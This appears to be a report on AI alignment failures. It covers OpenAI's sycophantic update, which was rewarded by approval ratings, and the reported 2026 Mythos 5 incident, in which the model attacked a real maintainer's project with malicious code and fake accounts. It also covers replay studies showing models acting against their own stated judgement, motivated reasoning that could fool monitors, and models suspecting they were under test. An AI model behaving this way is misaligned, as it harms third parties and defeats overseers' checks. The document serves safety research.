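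OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company sided with the users and released the update. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, even though its model specification explicitly discourages it.

The trial with users was an A/B test, so it had a control group, but it relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just rewarded the model for thumbs ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will score well on measures of approval whether or not its answers have improved.

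OpenAI first changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, then restored the previous version of the model. It also committed itself to several changes in how it approves releases:

- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even on the strength of testers' impressions and against good A/B results.
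- Some updates would go to volunteers first.
- OpenAI would improve its tests of whether models follow the specification.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The post describes no training runs that removed the changes one at a time, and it doesn't mention a KL penalty, so the case can't show whether one was in use and failed. The case is better evidence about written principles, because OpenAI's clear rule against sycophancy didn't prevent the behaviour when the rewards favoured it and no test would have revealed the conflict.

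The results of adherence tests can depend on how the answers are graded. In the earlier stress tests of OpenAI's specification, the failure rate depended heavily on how many AI judges had to object. A developer's tests can also understate how serious a problem becomes in practice. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic said the incidents were more serious than the forms of the same behaviour it had described in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models.

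### A model that acts against its stated judgement

A similar incident led to an experiment that compares a model's statements about an action with its behavior. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model instead submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

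Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 test runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run without internet access. They started from a summary of the model's work up to just before it submitted the malicious code. Long tasks often require such summaries because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated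 tools or asked it directly about the attack.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, and it did so more often with more clarifications. Its behaviour did not measurably change, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly prohibiting the attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

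Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. That result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between statements and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

To see how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not:

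| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

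A low attack rate is not always reassuring. GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. Opus 5 also ran the simulations and classified all the results, including its own.

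### Methods that rely on a model's judgement

Constitutional AI, self-critique and debate with an AI judge all rely on a model's verdicts, so they work only if those verdicts are right and training makes the policy act on such verdicts. In the replays with many clarifications, Mythos 5's verdict was usually right but had no effect on what it did. A developer who finds that a model can label harmful actions correctly has therefore learned little about whether it will avoid those actions halfway through a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long tasks than to direct questions.

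A correct verdict could still be useful if a separate copy of the model had to approve each action. That check would have stopped most of these attacks with enough clarifications, but with few clarifications the copy would often have approved them, because Mythos 5 tended to say the maintainer was simulated. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a staged target in 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, though many human programmers keep such a file.

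Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments of this kind, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning. The count partly reflects how often a model reached that conclusion, since a model that says the maintainer is real does not need these arguments. But Mythos 5 also became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the work went on and the researchers repeated the question after every turn, although the evidence did not support this.

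Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed another of the company's incidents because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. A critic in a debate would be rewarded for challenging that reasoning, but it would need evidence that the target was real, and the judge would have to give that evidence more weight than Mythos 5 did.

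The researchers suspect that training favours models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. A reward based only on whether the model found the protected data would have this effect, because an attack on a stranger would score as well as a permitted route. AISI had no access to the details of Mythos 5's training, so its evidence for this explanation is indirect. Anthropic could test the explanation by training copies of the model with and without a penalty for going out of scope, then repeating the replays.
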